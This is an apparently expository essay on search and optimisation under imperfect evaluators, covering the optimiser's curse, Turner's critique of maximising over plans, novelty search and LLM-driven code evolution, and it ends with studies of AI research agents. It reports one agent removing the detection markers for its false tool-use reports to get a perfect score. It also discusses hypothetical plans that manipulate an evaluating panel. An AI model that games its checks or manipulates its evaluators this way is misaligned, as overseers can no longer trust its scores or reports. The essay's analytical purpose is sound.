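All these results assume that every variant moves in the right direction, but blind changes to a working program mostly break it. Suppose only one variant in a thousand moves towards the target and the evaluator discards the rest. A hundred variants would usually contain no improvement. A million would contain about a thousand useful ones, so the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … would stop after about a thousand terms, at 7.5, instead of reaching 14.4. The estimate of 2 ln n therefore describes a search that already has good guidance, and the model leaves out the effort needed to get that guidance.

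The model also keeps the agent's learning ability and step size fixed. The agent decides how many variants to try but never gets better at proposing them, so it approaches a fixed target at a steady rate. The model is therefore more useful for deciding how much to search in one round of improvement than for predicting whether successive rounds would speed up.

### When the scores contain errors

So far the evaluator has always recognised the best candidate. Suppose instead that each candidate's true value comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator adds an independent random error with the same distribution. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates then has a score of 3.5 but a true value of 1.8. Because true value and error vary equally, each contributes half of the winning score on average.

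| Number of candidates | Score of the winner | True value of the winner | True value with a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

More search still helps here, but the winner's score overstates its true value by more as the search grows. The evaluator's errors also waste much of the search, so 16 candidates with a perfect evaluator would do as well as 100 with this one, and about 2,000 would do as well as a million.

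An optimiser in this position can gain more by improving its evaluator than by trying more candidates. Suppose it can run 200 evaluations. If it scores 200 candidates once each, the winner's true value averages 1.9. If it scores 100 candidates twice each and averages the two scores, the winner's true value averages 2.05. It could save effort by rescoring only the most promising candidates. But rescoring doesn't help with mistakes the evaluator makes every time, as when a test never checks one important feature.

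*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the general problem. Even if an analyst's estimates are right on average, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated. With three options of equal true value and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average error rises to about 2.

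The average disappointment from picking the highest estimate shrinks as the gap between the best option and the others grows, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributes the original figures to a mistake in their simulation. When three options have true values one standard deviation apart, picking the highest estimate finds the best option 73 per cent of the time, but the average disappointment is still 0.54, rather than the 0.22 they had published. At two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21 rather than 0.05.

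Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected of a typical option, and to move unreliable estimates further. In the example with equal variation in merit and error, this halves every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change if some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose plan A scores 4 with an error of 2 standard deviations, and plan B scores 2 with an error of half a standard deviation. The corrected values are 0.8 for A and 1.6 for B. Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the whole set of options to work out how far to correct each estimate. A paper that overlapped considerably with theirs appeared a year later, according to its co-author in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog.

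This advice is compatible with Weitzman's preference for long shots because the two apply to different situations. Opening one of Weitzman's boxes reveals its true value before you decide whether to keep it, so uncertainty gives you a chance of a large gain with little to lose. Smith and Winkler's decision-maker must commit based on an estimate. A laboratory should therefore be quick to test a strange idea with an enormous predicted benefit, but reluctant to build its next model around that idea before testing it.

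### When more search makes things worse

Normally distributed errors do less harm to a search because very large ones are so rare. Suppose merit is normally distributed but errors follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2. In a million candidates, the largest error is typically over 1,000, and the next largest is hundreds of points smaller. Merit nearly always lies between −5 and 5, so it almost never affects which candidate wins, and the winner is no better on average than a candidate picked at random. A small search would do better because it is less likely to include an enormous error, so merit can still affect the outcome.

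If true values have a heavier tail than the evaluator's errors, and those errors are normally distributed, the top score after a long search reflects almost entirely true value. So the danger depends on whether the evaluator's extreme errors are larger and more frequent than extreme true values. A small trial gives little evidence either way. If one candidate in 100,000 triggers a serious bug in the evaluator, a trial of 1,000 candidates has a 99 per cent chance of missing it, while a search of a million has almost no chance of avoiding it.

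An evaluator can also be consistently wrong. Lo and Zhao extend their model to an agent whose evaluator has the wrong target for the proportion of bets. They prove that the agent approaches this target exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one, and that generating more variants only gets it there sooner. The evaluator's scores don't reveal the error, because they improve as the agent nears the wrong target.

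A slightly wrong target can still be worth pursuing. If the best proportion is 60 per cent and the agent starts at 40, moving to an evaluator's target of 55 eliminates about 94 per cent of the lost growth. If the target is 80, the agent passes the best proportion and ends up losing about 30 per cent more growth than it did at the start. Stopping early would have been better, but the agent could not tell from the evaluator's scores when to stop.

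The population can recover in the model because individuals that already behave correctly have more offspring and eventually take over. But with a target of 55 per cent, the remaining loss would take about 68 generations to halve in the long run, while the agent's distance from its target shrinks substantially in every generation. The smaller the evaluator's error, the slower the population recovers. Recovery requires that some correctly behaving individuals survive and that reproduction depends on real results. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent would be competitors with better evaluators and customers who can tell the difference.

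Lo and Zhao illustrate the danger with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that modify their own code. One of its agents was supposed to stop falsely reporting that it had used tools. It got a perfect score by removing the markers the evaluator used to detect these false reports.

### Should an agent look for the highest-scoring plan?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that a sensible agent wouldn't search all possible plans for the highest-scoring one, as AIXI roughly does, even if it had unlimited computing power. Considering one more plan does no harm if the agent ignores bad plans, but Turner points out that to do this it must be able to recognise them.

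Turner imagines an AI system that is meant to produce diamonds and a panel of people who evaluate its plans. The possible plans include every long sequence of actions, and some of those sequences would manipulate or confuse the panel into awarding an absurdly high score. An honest plan for making diamonds would score lower, so a search through all the plans would select a manipulative one. Giving the panel thousands of years to think would not solve this, because some plan could impair its members' judgement first. Replacing the panel with a formula that counts diamonds in a predicted future would lead the search to plans for which the prediction is wrong. Turner doubts that anyone could write an evaluator without any such flaw.

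He also compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child cares about working hard. The other cares only about choosing plans his mother would rate highly. At first they behave alike. As the second child learns more about his mother, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly better ratings to plans that involve being near the gym. If he became clever enough, he might find a meaningless pattern of scribbles that would make her give a rating of ten million. The first child has no reason to look for the scribbles, because they wouldn't help him work hard.

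Turner concludes that an agent that cared about diamonds would avoid this kind of search, because it could foresee that the search would end in a plan that fooled its evaluator and produced few diamonds. It would instead start from a rough plan, think of some changes, and adopt those it expected to produce more diamonds. His sketch of such a program considers five changes at a time. The agent could still choose badly, just as a researcher in a bad mood might choose the wrong one of three projects, but nobody would have designed the options to exploit its errors.

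Choosing the highest-scoring of n independent proposals makes any particular kind of candidate at most n times as likely to be selected as it would be from a single proposal. Suppose one in every billion proposals is a bad one that the evaluator scores above all the good ones. The highest-scoring of five proposals then has at most a five-in-a-billion chance of being one of these, while the highest-scoring of ten billion almost certainly is one. A good proposal distribution lets an optimiser succeed with fewer proposals, which saves computation and reduces the risk of selecting a candidate the evaluator overrates.

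One reply from Turner's critics is that he has only moved the problem, because somebody still has to give the agent the right goal. If its trainers accidentally rewarded it for pictures of diamonds or for clear stones, it might cover the world in pictures or quartz without deceiving any evaluator. Turner's defenders answer that an agent seeking high scores can also end up with the wrong goal, and that it has an incentive to deceive its evaluator even if training goes exactly as planned. They also think an agent's values can be somewhat imperfect without leading to disaster, much as two students can care about school in slightly different ways and both do well. The critics agree that values needn't be perfect, but say the same of evaluators, which only need to be good enough that this particular agent can't exploit them.

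Critics also question whether considering only a few plans makes an agent safer. A very capable agent's first three ideas would already have been heavily selected, during its training or in its own thinking, and that selection could have favoured the wrong things. Without such heavy selection, the agent would probably not be very capable.

Even an agent that really values diamonds might run into the problem by accident. If it looks for cheaper ways to run its factories and finds one that leaves impurities in the stones, it has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. If it looks hard enough for savings, it will keep finding cases where its idea of a diamond is least clear. Turner's defenders expect such an agent to notice this and be careful, because it would not want to make something else. That seems reasonable for flaws it can recognise, but being careful gives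 it less protection against flaws it can't.

A more practical objection is that on some tasks an agent has no examples to copy and few chances to practise, so it has to plan using its own estimate of what is good. One compromise is to choose at random from the top 1 per cent of proposals, which makes picking one that fools the evaluator at most 100 times as likely as if the agent chose at random from all of them. Turner replies that this works only if most of the original proposals are sound, and that somebody has to decide which distribution to draw them from.

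His argument is convincing against searching through every possible plan, which no real system can do. For systems that people can build, the critics' question about where the proposals come from matters more. Training a model on an evaluator's scores makes high-scoring proposals more common, including those that score highly only because the evaluator is wrong. The share of proposals affected by a mistake could rise from one in a billion to one in ten, and a search of five proposals would then have a 41 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

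## Where loosely directed search does well

A search guided by a perfect measure of progress towards a goal can still get stuck, because the route to the goal may pass through candidates that score badly. For this reason, a search that ignores the goal sometimes reaches it first.

### When the goal misleads

An objective is deceptive if following it takes a search away from what the searcher wants. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder as you pull your fingers apart. To escape, you have to push them together first. An optimiser that kept only changes that moved the fingers further apart would never get out.

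Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on a simulated robot in a maze. The robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest wall and four that show the direction of the goal, and a small neural network turns their readings into movements. The search looks for a network that can steer the robot to the goal within a fixed time. It can get stuck if it scores networks in an obvious way, by how close the robot is to the goal when time runs out, because both mazes have dead ends that stop just short of the goal. A robot that drives into one scores well, and most small changes to its network make the score worse. In the harder maze, the search has to go through networks with much lower scores before it finds one that succeeds.

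Novelty search, which the same two researchers introduced in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), scores each robot by how much its behaviour differs from what earlier robots did. The score of a behaviour x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours found so far, and dist measures how much two behaviours differ. Suppose that "behaviour" just means the place where the robot stops, and that k is 3. A robot that stops 2, 3 and 4 metres from its nearest predecessors scores 3. One that stops in a crowded dead end, 10, 20 and 30 centimetres from its nearest predecessors, scores 0.2, even if the goal is on the other side of the wall.

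As in ordinary evolution, the program breeds new networks from those with the highest scores. It also adds any behaviour above a set level of novelty to a permanent archive, so that later robots score low for repeating it. It checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to know when to stop.

Novelty search found successful networks in significantly fewer trials than the same evolutionary method did when it rewarded closeness to the goal. In a second experiment, it produced simulated two-legged robots that walked significantly further than those selected for walking far. Rewarding distance can favour robots that fall forwards as far as possible, which probably doesn't lead to walking. Novelty search soon runs out of new ways to fall, and then only robots that stay upright for a while can score well.

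Novelty search uses earlier results to decide what to try next, so it is not blind. It also has much less to cover than an exhaustive search. If a maze has 1,000 distinguishable stopping places, there are at most 1,000 behaviours to find, however many networks could produce them. Lehman and Stanley's method starts with small networks and gradually adds parts, so it tends to find simple behaviours first.

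But novelty search requires someone to decide which differences in behaviour count. Recording the robot's position at ten moments instead of one could give up to 10³⁰ behaviours. Walls and the robot's speed rule out most of them, and Lehman and Stanley report that their maze result held up with more detailed descriptions. Still, *NOVELEAT* lists large search spaces as a weakness of the method. In a maze with a clear path to the goal, rewarding closeness to the goal would work well, while novelty search would waste time exploring the other corners. Lehman and Stanley recommend it mainly for deceptive problems. Some researchers think the field has exaggerated the importance of deception, while one concluded that every challenging problem involves some.

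*NOVELEAT* also describes an experiment with Picbreeder, a website where people breed images by picking the ones they like. Stanley and Brian Woolley used some of the resulting images as targets for an evolutionary search, which could not reproduce them at the same level of sophistication. They concluded that an objective leads a search away from more interesting results. However, Picbreeder's users were not aiming for those images, and a second group of users probably wouldn't find them either. The experiment suggests that a search without a target can find good things that nobody would have reached by aiming at them, but it gives no reason to search that way for something you have already chosen.

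### Random search against a grid

Before training a neural network, engineers choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. A common way to choose them was grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each setting. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) showed that trying random combinations is usually more efficient.

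Suppose only one of two settings matters. A three-by-three grid tests only three values of the important setting, three times each, while nine random trials test nine different values. The problem gets worse as the number of settings grows. Even with only two values for each of seven settings, a grid needs 128 trials.

Bergstra and Bengio tuned a small network with seven settings on eight image-recognition tasks that an earlier study had used. Eight random trials matched or beat grids averaging 100 trials. They estimated each setting's effect on the results and found that only one to four mattered much on any one task. The learning rate always mattered, but the other important settings differed from task to task, so no single small grid would have suited them all.

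This compares two undirected methods, since a grid doesn't learn from its results either. Some tasks were also easy for random search. On one, between an eighth and a quarter of all combinations gave nearly the best performance, so four to eight guesses were enough. People had also helped by choosing a sensible range for each setting. When Bergstra and Bengio added several ways of preparing the images, many of them harmful, random search needed 32 trials instead of eight to beat the grids consistently. With 64 or more trials, it found better networks than it had in the smaller space.

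On a harder problem with 32 settings, random search did as well as experts' careful combination of manual and grid search on four of seven data sets, and better on one. Bergstra and Bengio still thought that methods that learn from earlier trials could probably improve on random search, and proposed it as a baseline for judging them. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* introduces two such methods, which choose each trial by its expected improvement.

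### Evolving programs with a language model

Random changes to a computer program usually break it, which long limited what evolution could do with code. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from DeepMind, have a language model write the changes instead. The user supplies a problem and a program that scores solutions. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It picks some earlier programs from an archive, favouring high scores and variety.
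2. It puts them in a prompt and asks the language model for a better program.
3. It runs the new program, scores the result and decides whether to add it to the archive.

One problem AlphaEvolve worked on was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. A solution consists of 78 numbers, two for the position of each circle and one for its radius, and is easy to check. The language model can usually write a program to search for the numbers rather than guess them itself. AlphaEvolve raised the best known total from 2.634 to 2.63586. It also found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11-dimensional space, one more than the previous record.

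ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, is an open-source system of the same type that aims to need fewer attempts. It discards programs too similar to earlier ones and treats the choice between several language models as a bandit problem. Like novelty search, these systems encourage variety, but they still pursue a goal, since a program's score affects whether they build on it.

### Simple methods against elaborate ones

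Systems like ShinkaEvolve can have tens of adjustable settings. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether this complexity helps by comparing such systems with two simple methods. Independent sampling is best-of-n with up to 2,000 programs that a language model writes from the same prompt. Sequential sampling starts by generating 20 programs. It then randomly picks three that ran successfully, regardless of score, and shows them to the model with their scores when asking for the next 20. After ten rounds it starts again from nothing.

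They tried both methods and ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little expert knowledge. Similar comparisons covered programming contests, with 50 programs per problem, and machine-learning competitions, with a limit of 24 hours. The machine-learning comparison was with AIDE, a system built for such competitions.

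| Problems | Elaborate system | Independent sampling did as well or better | Sequential sampling did as well or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
| 10 programming contest problems | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 2 | 6 |

Counting ties in their favour makes the simple methods look a little better than they were. On the mathematical problems, independent sampling did somewhat worse than ShinkaEvolve, with two wins, two ties and five losses, while sequential sampling did about as well, with four wins, two ties and three losses. The comparison used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and another run might have changed several results. But the researchers had good reason to give ShinkaEvolve a fair chance. Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI, one of ShinkaEvolve's creators helped with the runs,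 and the researchers adjusted its settings because the defaults were not competitive.

Feedback was necessary in the machine-learning competitions, where the first version of a program almost always failed to run because the instructions omitted details of the data. Gideoni and colleagues had to let both simple methods use error messages to fix their programs, and even then independent sampling usually lost.

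### The prompt and the search space

Changes to the prompt and the search space could matter more than the choice of search method. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for packing circles contains hints from experts, such as placing circles at the corners. ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. This is weak evidence by itself, because four successes in six runs would split this way one time in five if the prompt made no difference. The same hints made both simple methods slightly worse, perhaps because they addressed mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make. A comparison in which each system has its own prompt therefore can't show which search procedure is better.

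The uncertainty inequality is the clearest example of why the search space matters. In this problem, mathematicians study functions that may be negative near zero but not further out. They want to know how small the negative region can be for a function and its Fourier transform, which rewrites the function as a combination of waves. Each function gives a bound, and lower is better. Earlier mathematicians built their functions by adding up a few standard polynomials, and reached 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods searched the same family of functions, and all four stopped at 0.3521.

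Gideoni and colleagues then allowed four more polynomials in the sum and rescaled them all to make numerical errors less likely. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached a bound of 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, compared with about 0.0002 from searching with the old one.

Shrinking a space had the opposite effect. When Gideoni and colleagues banned circles with a radius above 0.1, all three methods got stuck at 2.514. They conclude from results like these that the search space sets a ceiling that most methods will reach with enough money. That fits several of the problems but not all nine. On the spheres problem, the simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, far below the record of 593. These methods either needed far more than $20 or lacked knowledge that AlphaEvolve had.

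A fourth experiment concerns the evaluator. The systems designed harnesses, each a series of up to ten calls to a small language model, to answer questions from a mathematics competition. They scored each design on 30 questions, asked three times each, and picked the best. On a new set of questions, the accuracy of the chosen designs fell by more than ten percentage points, and all of them did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

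Some of that fall came from harder questions, since the simple voting method also lost about five points. Much of the rest probably came from choosing the design with the highest score. Gideoni and colleagues' figures imply that luck moves a score from 90 answers by roughly two points either way. If 50 designs were equally good, the highest score among them would be about five points too high, an effect called the optimiser's curse. When the researchers retested the most promising designs more thoroughly before choosing, independent sampling found a design about as good as voting over ten answers.

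### Why this is not a success for blind search

Independent sampling doesn't use earlier results, but its proposals are still guided because they come from a language model trained on enormous amounts of code and mathematics. With Gemini, 2,000 samples matched ShinkaEvolve on some problems at the edge of mathematical knowledge. On those problems, the language model supplied nearly all the guidance, and ShinkaEvolve's rules for choosing which programs to improve added little.

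Some of the search also happened inside the programs. Each could run for five minutes, so 2,000 of them could use nearly seven days of processor time, much of it on standard directed methods that adjust numbers step by step.

The result is therefore evidence for using simple procedures when a strong model guides them. It is weak evidence of how they would perform with a weaker model, which would make good proposals less often. The result may also not hold for much larger budgets, although Gideoni and colleagues expect it to. They cite later work on theorem proving, in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at a cost of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

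### What elaborate search spends its effort on

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, give some idea of why the extra machinery adds so little. They recorded 121 runs of 100 attempts each, using four evolutionary systems, including ShinkaEvolve, on mathematical and programming problems.

In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines that the language model added to a program were identical to lines it had deleted earlier. This share rose during nearly every run. The repetition suggests that the systems often don't keep track of what they have already tried, although some of it comes from sensibly undoing bad changes or from common lines such as closing brackets. The best program was usually only four to six changes away from the starting program, so most of the 100 attempts were spent on branches that didn't lead to it.

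The systems also spent much of their effort on changes that seldom helped. They most often adjusted numerical settings, but the changes most likely to raise the score were bringing in an outside software library, making the program faster and changing its basic structure. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and tuned only their numbers, using a standard method that learns from each trial. After 24 trials each, 13 of the 15 programs matched or beat the best score that the language model had reached by the end of the run. On one geometry problem, tuning raised the score to 0.886, while the whole evolutionary run had ended at 0.521. For mathematical problems like these, a system could use the language model to find a good structure and then tune the numbers with a more directed method that needs less computation.

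They also took 36 prompts that had each led to a new best score during a run and sent each one to a language model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but a typical attempt recovered about three-quarters of the original score. The successes were thus partly repeatable, which fits the idea that the model and its prompt account for much of the score. Luck and selection may explain the remaining quarter.

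*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) offers evidence for loosely directed search. It describes an evolutionary system designed to get good results from cheap language models. The system begins by prompting a model for a series of solutions, each as different as possible from the ones before, and keeps even the bad ones as starting points. Its archive sorts programs by features such as how many loops they contain, and keeps only the best of each kind. A small model makes about 90 per cent of the later changes. From time to time, a larger model is given good programs of several kinds and must propose one of a different kind.

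LEVI, an open-source evolutionary system, got the best result on six of seven problems in computer systems research, such as scheduling database transactions. It usually cost $4.50 per problem, compared with $15 to $30 for other evolutionary systems. The other systems' figures came from earlier papers that used different models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the search method. A second comparison gave all the systems the same small model and 750 evaluations. On transaction scheduling, LEVI averaged 67.6 over three runs, ahead of OpenEvolve's 59.9. On a problem about renting cheap but unreliable computers, LEVI came close to its best score after about 50 evaluations, while OpenEvolve needed more than 600 to get near that score.

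Most of this advantage came from the varied starting points. Without them, LEVI's score on the computer-rental problem fell from 50.2 to 42.3, which was barely better than the original program's. The larger model was less consistently useful. On one problem, the small model stalled at 57.2 without it, compared with 63.9 with it, but on transaction scheduling the small model did slightly better alone.

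LEVI and the simple-baselines study can both be right. Gideoni and colleagues' simple methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can produce many good approaches without much help, while a small model may keep returning to the same idea unless it is forced to vary. If so, a well-designed search partly makes up for a weaker model. Nobody has tested this directly. The two studies used different problems, and LEVI's main experiments compare it with other evolutionary systems, not with independent sampling. LEVI's first step is also quite similar to sequential sampling, since both show a model earlier programs before asking for another. Tanveer's results are better evidence that variety helps than that complicated rules about which program to improve next do.

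### Ideas nobody has had yet

Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the uncertainty inequality, a kind of change that the systems they were testing couldn't make. Some sceptics of rapid self-improvement argue from steps like this that even a very intelligent system would have to reach major advances largely by chance, much as natural selection does. They reason that an optimiser can aim its search only if it can estimate how valuable a candidate would be. It can do this for small changes to an existing design by trying them out, but not for a major idea it hasn't had, because it doesn't know where the idea is, how to recognise it or how long finding it would take. One version of the argument is that a Babylonian mathematician whose thinking was sped up a million times would probably still not arrive at quantum physics soon.

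A search can be directed even though nobody can put a value on a specific idea before having it. Weitzman's rule for opening boxes needs only the probabilities of what each kind of box contains. A drug company knows that some families of molecules have succeeded more often than others, even though it doesn't know which molecule will work. Similarly, a technique that has worked on ten related problems is likely to work on the eleventh. AlphaZero's method, for example, works for both chess and Hex.

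An optimiser can also generate ideas cheaply and judge them afterwards, without knowing in advance what a good idea will look like. Suppose one idea in a thousand is a major advance and a full test costs $10,000. Testing every idea would cost $10 million per advance. Suppose there is also a $100 test that passes 90 per cent of the major advances and only 5 per cent of the rest. Screening 1,000 ideas with it would cost $100,000 and leave about 51 for the full test, reducing the cost per advance to around $680,000.

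LEVI uses a screen of this kind when it improves the instructions given to a language model. It tries a handful of varied instructions on all the available examples, then picks 30 or 40 examples on which those instructions rank in nearly the same order as on the full set. It uses this small set for most of the search. Across four tasks, LEVI needed fewer than half as many trial runs as GEPA, a competing system. LEVI's average score was slightly higher, although it did better on two tasks and worse on the other two.

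Screening stops helping if major advances look no better than bad ideas at first. If the cheap test passed only 5 per cent of major advances, the same share as for everything else, each advance would cost $12 million, more than with no screening. This is the problem of deceptive objectives again, and it is the part of the argument that remains valid. Some useful stepping stones will fail every test available at the time, and a system that always follows its best estimate will discard them. It will also miss ideas that it almost never proposes, however good its tests are.

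It makes sense to spend part of the budget on candidates that are different but not better, as LEVI does with its weak starting points and the Darwin Gödel Machine does by keeping an archive of agents. There is no general rule for the right share, because it depends on how often the best route passes through candidates that look bad, and a searcher can't easily learn that from the candidates it has kept.

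The argument also applies to human scientists, who have made major discoveries even though they can't value ideas in advance either. It therefore gives no particular reason to expect AI systems to be worse than people at making discoveries. The Babylonian's main difficulty may have been a lack of good instruments, which take time and materials to build. Quantum physics grew out of precise measurements of light and heat, and he could not have made those by thinking faster.

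## How AI research agents spend their effort

An AI agent given a research question and a budget must decide which ideas to try, how carefully to test each one and when to give up on it. In 2026 several groups recorded how agents made these decisions. The agents were language models in harnesses that let them write code, keep notes and run experiments for days at a time.

### Two open-ended questions

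In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two questions that human researchers had already spent months on. Those researchers had submitted their papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet published them, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question was whether developers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tables of data, such as clinical records, becomes less accurate on new data. An agent researched each question and wrote a paper, which researchers from the original projects then graded like a conference submission.

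Both agents ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra processor credits. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves, although most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected software errors to stop the agents. But the graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them quickly. The agent working on personality traits had planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods. It stopped after five hours because the first method had given some positive results, and it ignored the other two. The agent working on the detector rejected six approaches within its first 10 or 14 hours (Kirgis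 and colleagues give both figures). It then spent more than four days on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Six failures are poor evidence for that, because an approach the agent never tried might still work.

Each agent began with its most ambitious idea, so rejecting ideas too early left it with its weakest one. Weitzman's rule also favours trying long shots first, but it assumes that trying an option reveals its exact value, and a small test on artificial data reveals much less than that.

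After choosing a direction, the agents kept working hard on it. An AI reviewer reviewed their drafts in fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It found many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but listed them among minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither agent started again, though each could have launched a fresh copy of the model with no memory of the failed approaches. The reviewer's verdicts may not have been much help, because both papers were bad and nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good one.

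Both agents left most of their credits unspent, although they could check the balance at any time. One used just over a third of its $3,000 and the other about 40 per cent. The credits had no other use, so it made little sense to stop while their own reviewer was still rejecting the papers. But Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have changed the results, because the agents would probably have continued in the same direction.

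The researchers then repeated the detector task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's harness for coding agents. This agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It moved from one hypothesis to another for most of that time and began testing a candidate on a larger scale only after most of the money was gone. Unlike the Opus agents, which had committed to ideas too early, this one committed too late, but none of the agents tested a promising idea properly.

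The study covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and interpretation. They published the reviews and, for one of the questions, the agent's logs so that others can check. Bias could have lowered a borderline paper's score, but these papers weren't borderline. Both also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough to reject them without review.

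### Speedruns

In a speedrun, people compete to reach a fixed result as fast as possible, so an agent can quickly find out whether a change has helped. The nanoGPT speedrun requires training a small language model to a set standard on eight processors. The 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026 cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. METR classified these records and found that ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing work another 3.0 times, and newly invented ideas another 1.6 times. People set nearly all the records, so even human researchers got most of their progress here from known ideas.

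Four of the records credit an AI system together with a person. METR judged the ideas behind them shallow or moderate, and all four were imported or adapted. Four records are too few to show that AI systems are less inventive than people, because only about a third of the records after the first 20 were new inventions, and four of those records chosen at random would include no inventions about one time in five. The list also leaves out failed attempts and does not show how much the people directed the systems. One system, Station, found that the training program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

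Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, describes a more controlled test, with 153 runs by 18 models. The test used a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. The agents received a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600. They knew that a better method existed, but had no internet access. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times, and the average result had to beat the target by a margin that would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries.

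| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Share of gap to human record closed | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |

The table shows each model's best run, and some runs lasted much longer than others. After 24 hours, Fable 5 led Opus 5 by 35 steps, less than the usual difference of about 54 between two runs of the same model. But GPT-5.6 Sol's best run lasted twice as long as Opus 5's and made less progress, so extra time does not explain the whole ranking.

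Almost every model found the same promising ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. The successful changes resembled published ones, such as keeping the learning rate high for longer or averaging the network's weights near the end of training. The models differed mainly in how they tested these ideas.

Results vary from one training run to the next, so a single run can make a good change look bad. Suppose this variation is normally distributed and a change improves the result by one standard deviation. If an agent trains the old and new versions once each, the new one will look worse 24 per cent of the time. With three runs of each, this falls to 11 per cent, and with eight, to 2 per cent. Weaker models often rejected a whole family of ideas after one run, or after a crash caused by their own code. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful change because of its own bugs. Stronger models tested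 borderline ideas three times, and ran eight tests only when the earlier results justified it.

Stronger models also went back to rejected ideas after changing other parts of the program. Opus 5 set a new record by returning to a setting it had already tuned. Kimi K3 removed two changes that had produced its previous record, because a later change had made them useless. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that improved the result together, although each made it worse alone. A search that tested one change at a time and kept only improvements could not have found these pairs.

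Some models saved processor time by trying an idea in a small simulation first. This often helped them understand the method better, but the results could be misleading. Kimi K3 tuned one part of the training method until it worked almost perfectly in simulation, but real training then went slightly worse than before.

### An idea listed but not tried

The CIFAR-10 speedrun gives even quicker feedback. The task is to train a network on one processor until it recognises small images with 94 per cent accuracy, and the record stood at 1.98 seconds. In a July 2026 test, researchers ran three models five times each, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. Fable 5's best program took 1.83 seconds, 7.6 per cent less than the record. It trained on shrunken images first and full-size ones later. This technique was familiar for larger images but had not appeared in the public CIFAR-10 records.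 Fable 5 found some form of it in four of its five runs.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the record. When the researchers gave them an older program to start from, they improved it mostly by shortening the training and adjusting settings. Both models considered shrinking the images, but neither tried it. In one run, Opus 4.8 listed the idea, then wrongly recalled that a known program already used it. Shrinking the images was the right idea, and testing it would have taken a few seconds of processor time, so the models did not need a wider range of proposals.

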